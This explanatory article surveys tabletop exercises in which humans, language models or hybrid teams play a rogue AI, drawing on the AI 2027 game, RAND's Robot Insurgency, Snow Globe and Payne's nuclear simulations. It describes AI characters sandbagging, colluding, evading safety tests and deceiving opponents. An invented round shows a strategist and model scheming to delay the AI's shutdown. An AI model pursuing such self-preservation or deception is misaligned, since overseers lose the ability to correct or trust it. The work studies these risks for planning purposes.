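# Human and language-model teams playing a rogue AI in tabletop exercises

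## What is a hybrid red cell, and has one played a rogue AI?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion game in which people play the actors in a crisis that unfolds over several rounds. Armed forces and cybersecurity teams use these games to practice making decisions before a real crisis. In recent years, researchers have written exercises about advanced AI, including some about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The AI in these scenarios is often misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Journalists and players tend to call such a system a rogue AI.

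In a war game, the red cell is the player or team that acts for the adversary. When the adversary is an AI system, the red cell takes the AI seat, meaning the role of the AI in the game. A person can take that seat, and so can a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a hybrid red cell, at least one human and at least one language model both shape what the AI character does. For example, the model might draft several plans, and a human strategist might pick one and rewrite it.

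Players have a practical reason to want that kind of help, because whoever plays the AI has to play a character that becomes far more intelligent than anyone at the table during the game.

### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one of them terrible for humanity, and which one happens depends on the choices of a few powerful groups, such as the US and Chinese governments. The group also runs a tabletop exercise that starts from the same forecast, in which the players' choices can lead to other endings.

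Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in January 2025 after four years there, played the AI in one session. He published an account that June in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, and discussed it with Fortune's AI reporter. Twelve people took part, and the session lasted five hours. Goldman (2025), in *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it’s time to start gaming out*, lists the characters:

- the US President, the President's chief of staff and the branches of the federal government;
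- the Chinese government and Chinese AI companies;
- the government of Taiwan, and NATO;
- the leading Western AI company, its trailing competitors and the companies' own safety teams;
- the wider AI safety community, including groups such as METR and Apollo Research that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior;
- the public and the press;
- the AI systems themselves.

Each round took 30 minutes and represented a few months of the forecast, so five hours allowed at most ten rounds. In each round, the players negotiated, planned and chose their moves, which are the actions they declare for their characters. In another session of the same exercise, for example, the American AI refused to do any more work on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge of the labs, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.

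The adjudicator is the person or system that decides whether a declared move succeeds and what it achieves. In many games, the facilitator does this job. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided Adler's session. When nobody could say how an event would turn out, the players sometimes rolled a pair of physical dice.

Dice also set the AI's goals, because the AI Futures Project holds that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, a view Adler shares. Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would choose its own preservation over what was right for humanity if it had to pick one. Adler had to play to those goals, and an observer can use them to judge his role fidelity, meaning how closely a player's moves fit the goals and character assigned to the seat. Sacrificing his AI to save the world in round three, for example, would have been kind but out of character.

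The other players may not know the AI's goals. A participant in one session recalled a Western AI that was aligned, meaning that its goals matched what its developers intended, but the other players couldn't tell. Whenever the Western powers tried to draw out its full abilities, the AI's player declared that it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The others were horrified and assumed the worst. The player explained only after the game that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. The human characters spend much of this game guessing the AI's goals from its behavior, and how well they can guess depends on how carefully someone plays the AI.

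Partway through Adler's own session, a second player unexpectedly joined as a rogue AI in the hands of the Chinese government. Adler told Goldman that the biggest struggle for power might be among AI systems rather than between AI and people, and that humans should therefore monitor the channels AI agents use to pass messages. He also favored treating AI systems as security staff treat insiders with access to sensitive systems, with controls that hold even if the insider means harm. These lessons are sensible, but people played both AIs, so their dealings are evidence only of how informed humans imagine AI systems would bargain and collude.

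### The gap between player and character

Adler acknowledged the weakness in this arrangement: "My plans are probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up." He added that the AI should pretty quickly become smarter than he is.

The handicap grows as the game proceeds. At the start, the AI character is not very far ahead of a well-informed person, who can play it convincingly. By the last rounds, the character has been improving itself for months or years of game time, but only a few hours have passed for its player. Any takeover by a superhuman AI would happen in those late rounds.

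Rules can make up some of the difference. If the scenario gives the AI superhuman powers of persuasion, the player only has to declare whom the AI is trying to win over, and the adjudicator can credit the character with the skill. Hacking and weapons research can work the same way. But such rules cannot supply strategy. Somebody in the AI seat still has to think of approaching the chief of staff before the President, or of staying quiet for another two rounds.

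The AI's player also has limited attention. The forecast describes an AI system in 2027 as an enormous number of copies working at once for months, but the player has only half an hour, and other players keep coming over to talk.

A language model could help with both difficulties, since it can produce many candidate plans in a few minutes and keep track of several threads while the human negotiates. Like the human, it is not a superintelligence, so it can at most narrow the gap. It might not do even that if its plans are duller than the human's or if it plays the villain badly. The weaknesses in human play are a reason to try adding a model, but they don't show that it would help.

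### Human-only, model-only and hybrid play

Human experts have traditionally played the adversary. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes this approach as sometimes fairly effective, but costly, hard to scale and dependent on the availability and biases of individual analysts. The report covers the NATO Arctic AI Wargame, whose organizers wanted to know whether AI could simulate an adversary well enough to be useful in crisis planning. Most earlier work had treated AI as an assistant to human decision-makers. The simulated adversary in the Arctic game was a state, so the exercise is directly relevant to using models as red players but only indirectly relevant to having them play a rogue AI.

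Three terms describe who supplies the moves in a given seat:

- **Human-only play:** all moves come from people.
- **Model-only play:** all moves come from a language model working from instructions set before the game.
- **Hybrid play:** at least one human and at least one model both shape the moves while the game is running.

A group of people playing the AI together is still classified as human-only, whatever its size. In The Treacherous Turn, a tabletop role-playing game, the players scheme together as a single misaligned AI in the modern world, and a game master controls the humans who oppose them. Kokotajlo (2023) presented the game on the forum LessWrong in *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)*.

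In model-only play, a person still writes the model's instructions and may think hard about what a misaligned AI would want. The play counts as model-only because that person has no say once the game begins, even if the model makes a foolish move.

In a hybrid red cell, the human can usually choose among, edit or reject the moves the model proposes. This may be called the selection step. Suppose the dice have given the AI Adler's goals and the US government has just announced an inspection of the leading company's data centers. The strategist describes the situation to the model, which proposes five responses. The strategist discards two because they would expose the AI at once, combines two others and declares the result to the table. The adjudicator then decides what happens. Both the strategist and the model have shaped the move, and an observer who saw only the declaration could not tell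 what each had contributed.

Some cases fall near the boundary. Play is model-only if a person reads out a model's moves without authority to change them. If the person has that authority but accepts every proposal, the team is a hybrid, because accepting a move is also a choice. A player might also do all the planning alone but ask a model a factual question, such as how much electricity a large data center uses. If the answer changes the move, that team is a hybrid too, though the model's part is small. Because "hybrid" covers such different teams, a useful account of a session would have to record what each partner did.

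A red cell is a hybrid only if humans and a language model play it together, so a model elsewhere in the game doesn't count. For example, a Contrary Research game set in a world inspired by AI 2027 has an AI game master, but that makes the model the adjudicator and doesn't tell us who plays the adversary. Software for mixed play exists. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes Snow Globe, a platform that can augment human players in open-ended war games and automate parts of the games.

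### Who has held the AI seat?

There appears to be no public first-hand account of a hybrid red cell playing a rogue AI. Such a team may still have played, since most sessions are private and players who write about them tend to describe the plot and say little about how they prepared their moves. Some also write under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. A player who consulted a chatbot between rounds might not have thought it worth mentioning.

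Several public accounts describe a player in the role of the AI. Adler's gives the fullest description of what playing the role is like. Another comes from a session of the AI Futures Project's exercise that used a variant scenario called "Optimal China."

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the group's policy proposal, Plan A, under which humanity would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* draws partly on tabletop exercises. In a session with a premise similar to Plan A, the US executive was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participants expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the "Optimal China" variant, which gave the worry and competence to China's leaders instead.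 Those leaders regarded both the risk of extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable, while the other human players behaved roughly as people expect their real counterparts to behave.

A mediocre red cell might also have won against such weak opposition, so the result shouldn't be credited to brilliant play in the AI seat. The United States was ahead and did not care about the risk of a takeover, so China had little to offer it. China also had much less leverage to push for a pause than the US had in the earlier session, because the US has more computing power and international influence. The scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Some of those involved thought afterwards that China could have played more boldly.

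The session is better evidence of how much work playing the AI involves. The AI player drew goals from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. One goal was to follow the developer's specification, so the players referred to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The resulting AI sought power strongly but stayed within certain ethical limits. The American labs' safety tests missed the problem because they looked mainly for egregious acts that this AI would not have committed.

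The player also had to represent more than one AI. Copies of the same model can work under different system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before it starts work, and in this game such copies often came into conflict. When a power struggle broke out inside an American lab, it began to matter who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the prompts. There were in principle thousands or millions of factions, and the players could not list the goals of every one. Because the largest five held about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, the players reasonably treated the world as having a few major AI factions and many minor ones.

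One participant concluded that an AI could take over by persuasion quite early, before its persuasive abilities became superhuman, because by then everyone important would have an AI adviser. The same participant was unsure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the tabletop games. That doubt is fair, because persuasion in a game works as well as the scenario and the adjudicator allow, so the AI player's success with it doesn't show how well it would work in the real world.

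Shorter recollections of other sessions show how much the outcome can depend on who plays the AI and which goals they receive. In one, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to set off a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences. The idea that a misaligned AI faces its own alignment problem is strategically interesting, but this account is an anecdote a few lines long, and people retell the sessions that make good stories. The participant in the session where the American AI withheld its labor did not consider that game realistic, since it had started from an optimistic mix of AI values.

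In other exercises about advanced AI, no one plays the AI. The best documented of these is Intelligence Rising. According to its project page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, researchers from the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game so that decision-makers could stress-test their assumptions about AI. It has gone through five versions, including an online role-playing game and an educational board game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years, far more play than anything published about the AI 2027 exercise covers.

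Players in those games, however, take the roles of government leaders and company executives, as Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes. AI is something they develop, race for and try to govern. The main findings of Gruetzemacher and colleagues reflect this design: races to build AI are destabilizing, international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and corporate and national interests are hard to reconcile. The facilitators' experience helps explain how people behave in such games, but the 43 games do not count as trials of a human playing a misaligned AI.

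RAND, an American policy research organization, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency in which nobody played the rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025, each with 11 to 14 participants. Current and former officials and policy analysts played senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and had two turns.

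In the first turn, a cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

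The script requires no preparation from participants, and it let RAND give four groups nearly the same crisis and compare what they did. A live red cell would have led each group through a different crisis. But a script cannot react to what the players do, and the most important finding of Smith and colleagues suggests that this can matter a lot. Participants chose their response based on whom they blamed, and they regarded the response to China as incompatible with the response to a rogue AI. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for an assertive response, but if a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks.

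An obvious move for a player in the AI seat would have been to prolong the doubt by planting evidence against Beijing. The scripted agents could not do this, and the truth came out in turn two as scheduled. Participants also said that they needed to understand a rogue agent's motivations and psychology before they could communicate with it. In Adler's game, the other characters could ask the AI directly, though it might deceive them.

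The AI Futures Project has plans that would bring language models into its game. In 2025 it advertised for a developer to build an online version of the exercise, which it eventually wants millions of people to play. Language models could play the other characters, so the game would not need a facilitator. A person who chose to play the President might then face an AI seat played only by a model. Someone who chose the AI would play it alone against governments and companies run by models. Neither arrangement is a hybrid red cell, but a designer could create one by letting the player in the AI seat ask a model for draft moves.

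## How is the work divided between the human and the model?

In each round of a tabletop exercise, whoever plays the AI has to take in what has changed, decide what the AI wants, think of possible moves, talk to the other players and declare a move that the adjudicator can judge. The four arrangements below, listed roughly by how much the model decides, cover most of the ways a hybrid red cell can split these jobs. The closest working examples come from cybersecurity training, a video game and conventional war gaming, and none of them involved a team playing a rogue AI.

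However the work is divided, the team first needs to know what it is playing. The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players, had a three-person faction called "The AI". In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer who attended a playtest recalls that players weren't sure whether this faction was a superintelligence or a group of malicious people using AI models with the safeguards removed. With the same vague brief, the human on a hybrid team could play one of these while the model drafts moves for the other.

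### The human plays and the model advises

1. The facilitator announces the new situation, and the human decides what the AI will try to achieve.
2. The human asks the model a narrow question, such as which governments would have to ratify a treaty.
3. The model answers, and the human uses the answer or ignores it.
4. The human negotiates with the other players and goes back to the model if another question comes up.
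5. The human writes the move and declares it.

The system in *AgentBnB* (2025) works much like this. It is a browser-based cybersecurity exercise inspired by the card game Backdoors & Breaches. A person responds to a simulated incident alongside teammates played by language models, and a separate model, the copilot, offers help during play. However, the players are defenders and the copilot is meant to teach, whereas an adviser to a rogue AI would need to suggest ways to win.

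### The model drafts and the human selects

1. The human types a short summary of the new situation. The model already has the AI's goals in its instructions.
2. The model drafts several different moves.
3. The human reads the drafts, then talks to the other players with those options in mind.
4. At the selection step, the human picks a draft, combines two, rewrites one or rejects them all.
5. The human declares the result.

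The drafts should propose different kinds of moves, since three versions of the same speech give the human little choice. One draft can propose doing nothing. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that war games give players a strong bias toward action that real life does not, and a misaligned AI might often do best by waiting.

### The human sets the strategy and the model works out the details

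1. The human writes a directive of a sentence or two, such as "Stay on good terms with both the company's board and the White House, and promise neither of them anything."
2. The model turns the directive into particular offers, letters and talking points for each of the other characters.
3. The human skims these, corrects any that go wrong and sends them.
4. When replies arrive, the model drafts answers that fit the directive.
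5. The human declares the overall move.

*Adaptive Command* (2025) applies a similar division of labor to StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. The player discusses strategy with a language model by text or voice. The model works with behavior trees, which are fixed decision procedures, to adapt play to the player's input and the state of the game. In a tabletop exercise, the details are mostly messages to people. Step 3 needs more care there than in a video game, because a badly worded message can commit the AI to something its human partner never intended.

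### The model plays and the human relays or vetoes

1. The human gives the model a full account of the situation, including what other players have said.
2. The model chooses a move and writes the words to go with it.
3. The human either accepts the move or vetoes it, in which case the model proposes another.
4. The human reads the move aloud.
5. If other players ask questions, the human types them in and reads out the model's answers.

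Without the veto in step 3, this is model-only play with a human voice.

In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), James Moorhouse, a war-gaming practitioner in Australia, describes having AI agents draft the scenario, play the red cell, record the data and make a first attempt at adjudication. The human sets the objectives, checks the output against a baseline and takes responsibility for the result. Moorhouse rates models as decent but imperfect red cells. This is one professional's judgment about war games in general, given without measurements.

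### Goals, game state and records

| Arrangement | Who holds the secret goals? | Who sees the game state? | Who speaks at the table? | What should the team log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model advises | The human | The human; the model sees only what the questions mention | The human | Questions, answers, declared move |
| Model drafts | Both | The human; the model sees a summary | The human | Summaries, all drafts, edits, declared move |
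| Model works out details | The human; the model may get only the directive | The human; the model also sees all written messages | The human aloud, the model in writing | Directives, messages, replies, declared move |
| Model plays | The model, and any human with a veto | Both, as far as the human can type it in | The human, in the model's words | All text to and from the model, vetoes and reasons |

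In a human-only game, keeping the goals secret is easy. They can come from dice, as in the AI 2027 exercise, or from the organizers. In the Intelligence Rising session that a player describes in *AGI development role playing game*, the game makers gave each group goals that the other groups were not allowed to know. A model that drafts moves needs the goals too, so they end up on a computer. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, recalls sitting across from the President and the chief of staff, with the AI safety community, played by one man, to the left. Other players at that table would soon see the AI's goals if a laptop displayed them. The team can avoid this by entering the goals before the session and keeping them off the screen during play.

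The game state also includes private information. The designer who wrote about The Endgame thinks the AI's true capabilities at any moment should probably be hidden from the other players, because people fear a misaligned superintelligence partly for its ability to surprise them. The facilitator would then have to brief the red cell separately, and someone would have to pass the briefing to the model.

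The model gets all its information about the room from its human partner, unless someone sets up a live transcript. Moorhouse warns that models rely heavily on whatever framing they receive. If the human types that the President is hostile, the model will probably write every draft for a hostile President, even if the person playing the President was only having a bad round. The human therefore influences the drafts well before the selection step.

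A chat log records what the team types but misses its spoken conversations. Smith and colleagues report that RAND put dedicated notetakers in the room for its Robot Insurgency exercise. A notetaker assigned to the red cell could record why the human dropped a draft. The log should also list what the AI says in public separately from what it does. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models led two fictional nuclear powers. The models could announce one intention and then choose a different action, and they did attempt deception. They also produced about 760,000 words of strategic reasoning. Researchers can search a record that long afterwards, but nobody could read it during a game, so a red cell also needs a short log with a few lines per round.

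### How Snow Globe passes moves between players

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, open-source software that lets people, models or both together handle each stage of a war game, from writing the scenario to analyzing the game afterwards. The games are open-ended, meaning players may try anything that would be possible in real life. Snow Globe comes from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies.

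The software has three kinds of participant. The control moderates the game and adjudicates. A player responds to events, and a team combines the responses of several players. A model or a person can fill the control's role or any player's. In a game between adversaries, a round goes as follows:

1. The control sends each player the history, which is a list of everything that has happened so far, with each entry labeled by its source.
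2. The software adds the player's persona, a written description of the character's outlook and aims, and a question: "What action or actions do you take in response?"
3. Each player writes a plan without seeing the others' plans.
4. The control collects the plans and works out what happens. If the control is a model, its instruction reads, "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month," with the period changed to suit the game.
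5. The outcome becomes part of the history for the next round.

By default, all players share one history. For games with secrets, the designer can give each player or team its own incomplete version. A game with a rogue AI would need this, because other players should not see the AI's private moves. The AI's goals would go in its persona, which the software sends only to the player concerned.

Whoever writes the persona for a hybrid red cell has a large say in how it plays, even if that person never works on a draft, because a few words in the persona can change the game a great deal. Hogan and Brennen ran a crisis between two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, with models playing both leaders. Each leader was either a "dove" who wanted to avoid war at all costs or a "hawk" who would accept war to achieve a national aim. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves,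 4 of 20 when only Crimsonia had a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the exact rates, and the characters were heads of state, not AI systems.

The team feature comes closest to the draft-and-select arrangement. A team looks like a single player to the control, but each member proposes a response and a designated leader combines the proposals into one answer. Hogan and Brennen suggest giving a human leader a staff of AI assistants, which could have different personas or even run on different language models. One assistant might propose cautious moves for the rogue AI and another bold ones. The software also allows the reverse, a hybrid team in which people propose moves and a model, as leader, decides the final answer.

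A person joins through a web page. According to the software's guide, also titled *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, the player enters an ID number and then sees one text box for incoming prompts and another for responses. The human gets the same prompts that a model in that seat would get, so neither has an advantage in information. The typed part of the log takes no extra work, because Snow Globe stores these prompts and responses as text files, and *Ice Orb*, a later package based on it, saves the game's files in the folder where the organizer starts it.

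Adjudication by a model needs closer watching. Hogan and Brennen found that when the results were poor, the model acting as control had often repeated itself or departed from the players' stated plans, usually by making up new ones. In a game with a hybrid red cell, the official history could include a scheme that neither the human nor the model in the cell had proposed. An organizer can catch this by comparing the declared move with the adjudicated result, if the log records the two separately.

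Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sees a general danger in using language models for open-ended war games, because a model's text can determine both what a character attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin argues that no such game should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, open to inspection, that the game is safe for that use. For a hybrid red cell, a sensible minimum is to keep the model that drafts the AI's moves separate from any model that judges them, because a single model might propose an attempt at persuasion and then rule that it worked.

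### A round of draft and select

The scenario, moves and timings in the following round are invented for illustration. One strategist and one model play an AI owned by a leading American company. The AI has the same goals as in Adler's session, so its own preservation comes first. The President has just proposed suspending the AI for six months while a commission reviews it, and Congress will vote in the next round.

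| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The facilitator announces the President's proposal. |
| 3–5 | The strategist types a summary of about 60 words. |
| 5–6 | The model drafts three moves of no more than 60 words each. |
| 6–8 | The strategist reads them. |
| 8–18 | The strategist talks to other players. |
| 18–21 | The strategist chooses and edits a move. |
| 21–22 | The model checks the edited move against the AI's goals. |
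| 22–24 | The strategist settles the final wording. |
| 24–30 | The players declare their moves and the facilitator adjudicates. |

In short form, the model's three candidates are:

- **A:** Support the suspension in public and offer to serve as the commission's technical adviser.
- **B:** Ask the company's chief executive to lobby the President for an exemption for hospitals that use the AI.
- **C:** Take no position, and carry on with ordinary work until Congress votes.

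Before the conversations, B looks best to the strategist. Then the President's player mentions that she doesn't trust the chief executive, and the chief of staff asks what would happen to the hospitals. B would send a good argument about the hospitals through the wrong person, and C would leave the AI's fate to Congress. A would make the AI look cooperative, but asking for an adviser's job on the commission would remind everyone that it has a stake in the result. The strategist keeps the public support from A, drops the request for a job, and makes B's argument about the hospitals to the chief of staff instead.

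The model's check turns up a problem. The edited move supports the suspension without conditions, so if everyone agrees, the AI gets switched off, which is the outcome it most wants to avoid. The strategist adds a condition and declares:

> The AI publicly supports the suspension. It tells the chief of staff that 300 hospitals depend on it, and proposes that the suspension start only when all of them have a working replacement.

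In a private note, the strategist tells the facilitator that the AI hopes the replacements will take years. The chief of staff's player decides how to respond to the proposal, and the facilitator decides how the hospitals and Congress react. The log would record that the model contributed the public support and the hospitals, and that the strategist chose the messenger and added the condition after the model objected.

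### What fits into half an hour

In the invented round, the strategist spends 11 minutes working with the model, 10 talking to people and 9 listening or declaring. The 11 minutes are spent mostly on typing, reading and deciding, with very little waiting for the model to write. Hogan and Brennen's simulation of a short exercise about AI incidents finished in under a minute on a consumer graphics card, while the same exercise can take a small group of people 20 minutes or more.

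Reading time is the easiest to cut. At 240 words a minute, three 60-word drafts take 45 seconds to read, leaving over a minute to think about them. A 1,000-word reply would take more than four minutes, and some of the assistants' replies in the CIA and IQT Labs game of April 2025 were longer than that. A strict word limit in the model's instructions probably matters more in this setting than a faster model.

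Using the model for advice takes the least time, because the human can stop asking for it. This suits a round in which everyone wants to talk to the AI, although a human who never gets back to the laptop plays without the model's help. Having the model work out the details is useful when the AI must deal with many parties at once, as in the "Optimal China" session with its several AI factions. But the human still has to check the results, and reading a dozen 80-word messages takes four minutes.

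Live conversation is hardest when the model plays and the human relays its words. Suppose two people can exchange a remark and a reply in 20 seconds, but it takes a minute when someone has to type the remark, wait and read out the answer. Ten minutes of negotiation then allows ten exchanges instead of thirty, and the other players may leave to talk to someone quicker. Voice input would help. Relaying works much better when everyone plays in writing, as in Snow Globe, where nobody has to answer immediately.

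Adding people to the red cell also eases the pressure. One can stay at the keyboard while another negotiates, provided they keep each other informed. In The Treacherous Turn, several people play one AI, and *The Treacherous Turn is finished* describes a web tool that keeps their notes, schemes and long-running computing tasks in sync. A commenter on the essay about The Endgame proposed letting an online crowd play the AI, so that it could think and act at a higher bandwidth than its opponents.

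Faster planning creates more work for the adjudicator. Another commenter, who had played in an AI Futures Project exercise and a shorter, similar game, felt that both depended too much on rulings the game master had to make in little time. A red cell that submits a page of model-written detail every round would make that problem worse, so the facilitator should limit the length of declarations.

Some games allow longer rounds. In Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame*, an adaptation of the AI 2027 exercise about the future of the animal movement, players negotiated over four rounds in three hours, about 45 minutes each. The extra 15 minutes would let a draft-and-select team talk to the other players, learn much more about what they want, and then ask for new drafts.

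A team can also change how it divides the work during the game. In the early rounds, the strategist can play the AI and occasionally ask the model for advice. Later, when every government wants an answer from the AI, the strategist might set the direction and leave most of the writing to the model. The log should record when the team switches, or a reader may credit the human with later moves that were mostly the model's work.

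## What does the language model contribute?

A language model is worth adding to a red cell if it gives the strategist something they would not have had in the same half hour without it. It might propose moves the strategist had not thought of, work out what the other players are likely to do, or supply expert knowledge. There is evidence on all three, but none from a team playing a rogue AI. The evidence on new moves comes mainly from people and models working together in an ordinary geopolitical game. The evidence on reasoning about opponents comes from models playing heads of state on their own, and the evidence on expert knowledge comes from a technical test rather than a game.

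### Moves the human had not considered

In April 2025 the CIA and IQT Labs ran a game in which six people developed a response to a crisis among countries with invented names. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, the players consulted one another and AI assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each player and assistant formed a hybrid team, but none of them played an AI character.

Before the game, the players picked their assistants from six personas. The Pacifist preferred the least aggressive course of action and the Aggressor the most aggressive. The Tactician focused on immediate problems, and the Strategist on long-term outcomes. The Detail Oriented persona wrote specific plans, while the Big Picture persona emphasized overall goals. The players used all six, and a persona could affect the advice even when the question didn't call for it. When asked about Ukraine, for example,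 the Tactician mentioned long-term considerations but stressed Ukraine's immediate role.

A cautious assistant and a bold one may not give a red cell very different drafts. In an earlier play-test, the organizers wrote a personalized assistant for each participant and were surprised by how alike the assistants were. That test used Mistral 7B, a small model that often recommended diplomatic negotiation even when that didn't fit its persona. The organizers found that larger models usually followed their personas better.

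In the survey after the April game, players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and the same share said it had helped them or their team achieve their goals.

These figures probably come from fewer than six people. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, and six whole-number ratings cannot average exactly 4.25, but both figures fit four respondents, three of whom said yes. The respondents were also reporting their own impressions to the organizations that had built the software and run the game. No control group played the same crisis without assistants, so nobody knows whether the players would have had the same ideas later or heard them from a colleague. The survey question asked only whether a suggestion was new to the player, and a player might not have considered a suggestion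 before because it was unwise.

The organizers list more modest uses of the assistants: getting oriented in the scenario, looking up facts, asking for explanations, comparing courses of action, organizing information and polishing written recommendations. The list doesn't include asking for unusual ideas, so the new suggestions may have come up while players were asking for something else.

How much a player got out of the assistant also seems to have depended on how they used it. One participant had much more experience writing prompts than the others. In the chat logs, this player asked for a wider variety of things and put more effort into refining the output. This player was also the only one to ask the assistant for its sources and reasoning. One such player is too few to separate the effects of experience and temperament, but a red cell should probably assign the assistant to someone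 who will challenge its first draft.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, about two and a half years before the leading models of late 2026. It also predates reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. The game is therefore weak evidence about how many good ideas a current model would offer.

Games that models played without people offer some evidence on originality. When ChatGPT played Russia in George Mason University's Arctic wargame, it posed specific dilemmas that split the allied players, though it did not always have a clear long-term aim. A less encouraging example comes from *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) by League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The paper describes a set of Napoleonic war games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812,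 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model apparently followed the historical record instead of responding to the game.

A model playing a rogue AI could do the same with the plot of a famous film, or with the AI 2027 scenario. League and Dawson expect models to try more novel approaches when given detailed information about the state of the game, but they haven't tested this yet. If they are right, a strategist who types a 60-word summary to save time may get more predictable drafts.

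### Reasoning about opponents

Much of the AI player's work is judging what other people believe and what they will do next. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a nuclear simulation in which models could announce one intention and act on another, which tested a version of this task. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the opposing leaders. All the players were models, and each represented a state.

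Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. In every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. **Reflection:** The model assessed the situation, including whether the opponent's past signals had matched its actions and how well the opponent could predict the model's own moves.
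2. **Forecast:** It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. **Decision:** It chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action.

Each side chose its action before seeing the other's choice. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see, and counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points. The accuracy of the forecasts can be measured the same way.

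| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further than signal | Action fell short of signal | Forecast within 50 points | Forecast at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 51% | 8% |

Payne considers the models' deception spontaneous. His main example is Claude, whose actions matched its signals 84% of the time at the low end of the ladder. In the middle range, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, and at the high end 60% did. In one game it signaled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, then threatened to destroy the opponent's major cities. Payne interprets this pattern as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later.

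The scoring probably exaggerates the pattern. A full-scale assault is only 30 points above border incursions on the ladder, so a model that announced one and carried out the other would be scored as a match. Near the top, the next option up is usually at least 100 points away, so even the smallest departure counts as a mismatch.

Another of Payne's examples is weaker than it looks. He describes GPT-5.2 as spending 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then exploiting it with a devastating strike. On the final turn, however, GPT-5.2 truthfully announced that it would launch a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. One of the simulation's random accidents then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war, which certainly surprised the opponent.

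Claude's private reasoning is better evidence. After an accident escalated one of its actions, Claude noted that the opponent didn't know it was an accident, and reasoned that this could provide cover for a deliberate escalation. A player in the AI seat needs to keep track in this way of what the AI knows, what the others know and what they wrongly believe. The design made deception easy to think of, although nobody instructed Claude to deceive. Claude had to give a signal and an action separately, and the design described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable.

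**Modeling the opponent.** All three models predicted their opponents' actions to within 50 points more than half the time. They also described one another perceptively. GPT-5.2 noted that Claude would jump several steps up the ladder when that was to its advantage, and Claude noted that GPT-5.2 repeatedly made threats it didn't carry out. But the design required the models to assess the opponent before acting, so the results don't show that a model would do this when simply asked for three possible moves. A strategist who wants this kind of reasoning should first ask for a short forecast of what each important player will do, and then ask for the possible moves.

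The worst forecasts came in games with deadlines. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory. GPT-5.2 had earlier failed to carry out a nuclear threat, which Claude interpreted as weakening resolve, so Claude expected at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini made a similar mistake against GPT-5.2, even after writing that the repeated false alarms might conceal preparations for a real strike. GPT-5.2's opponents were relying on a reputation that no longer applied, since it lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with deadlines.

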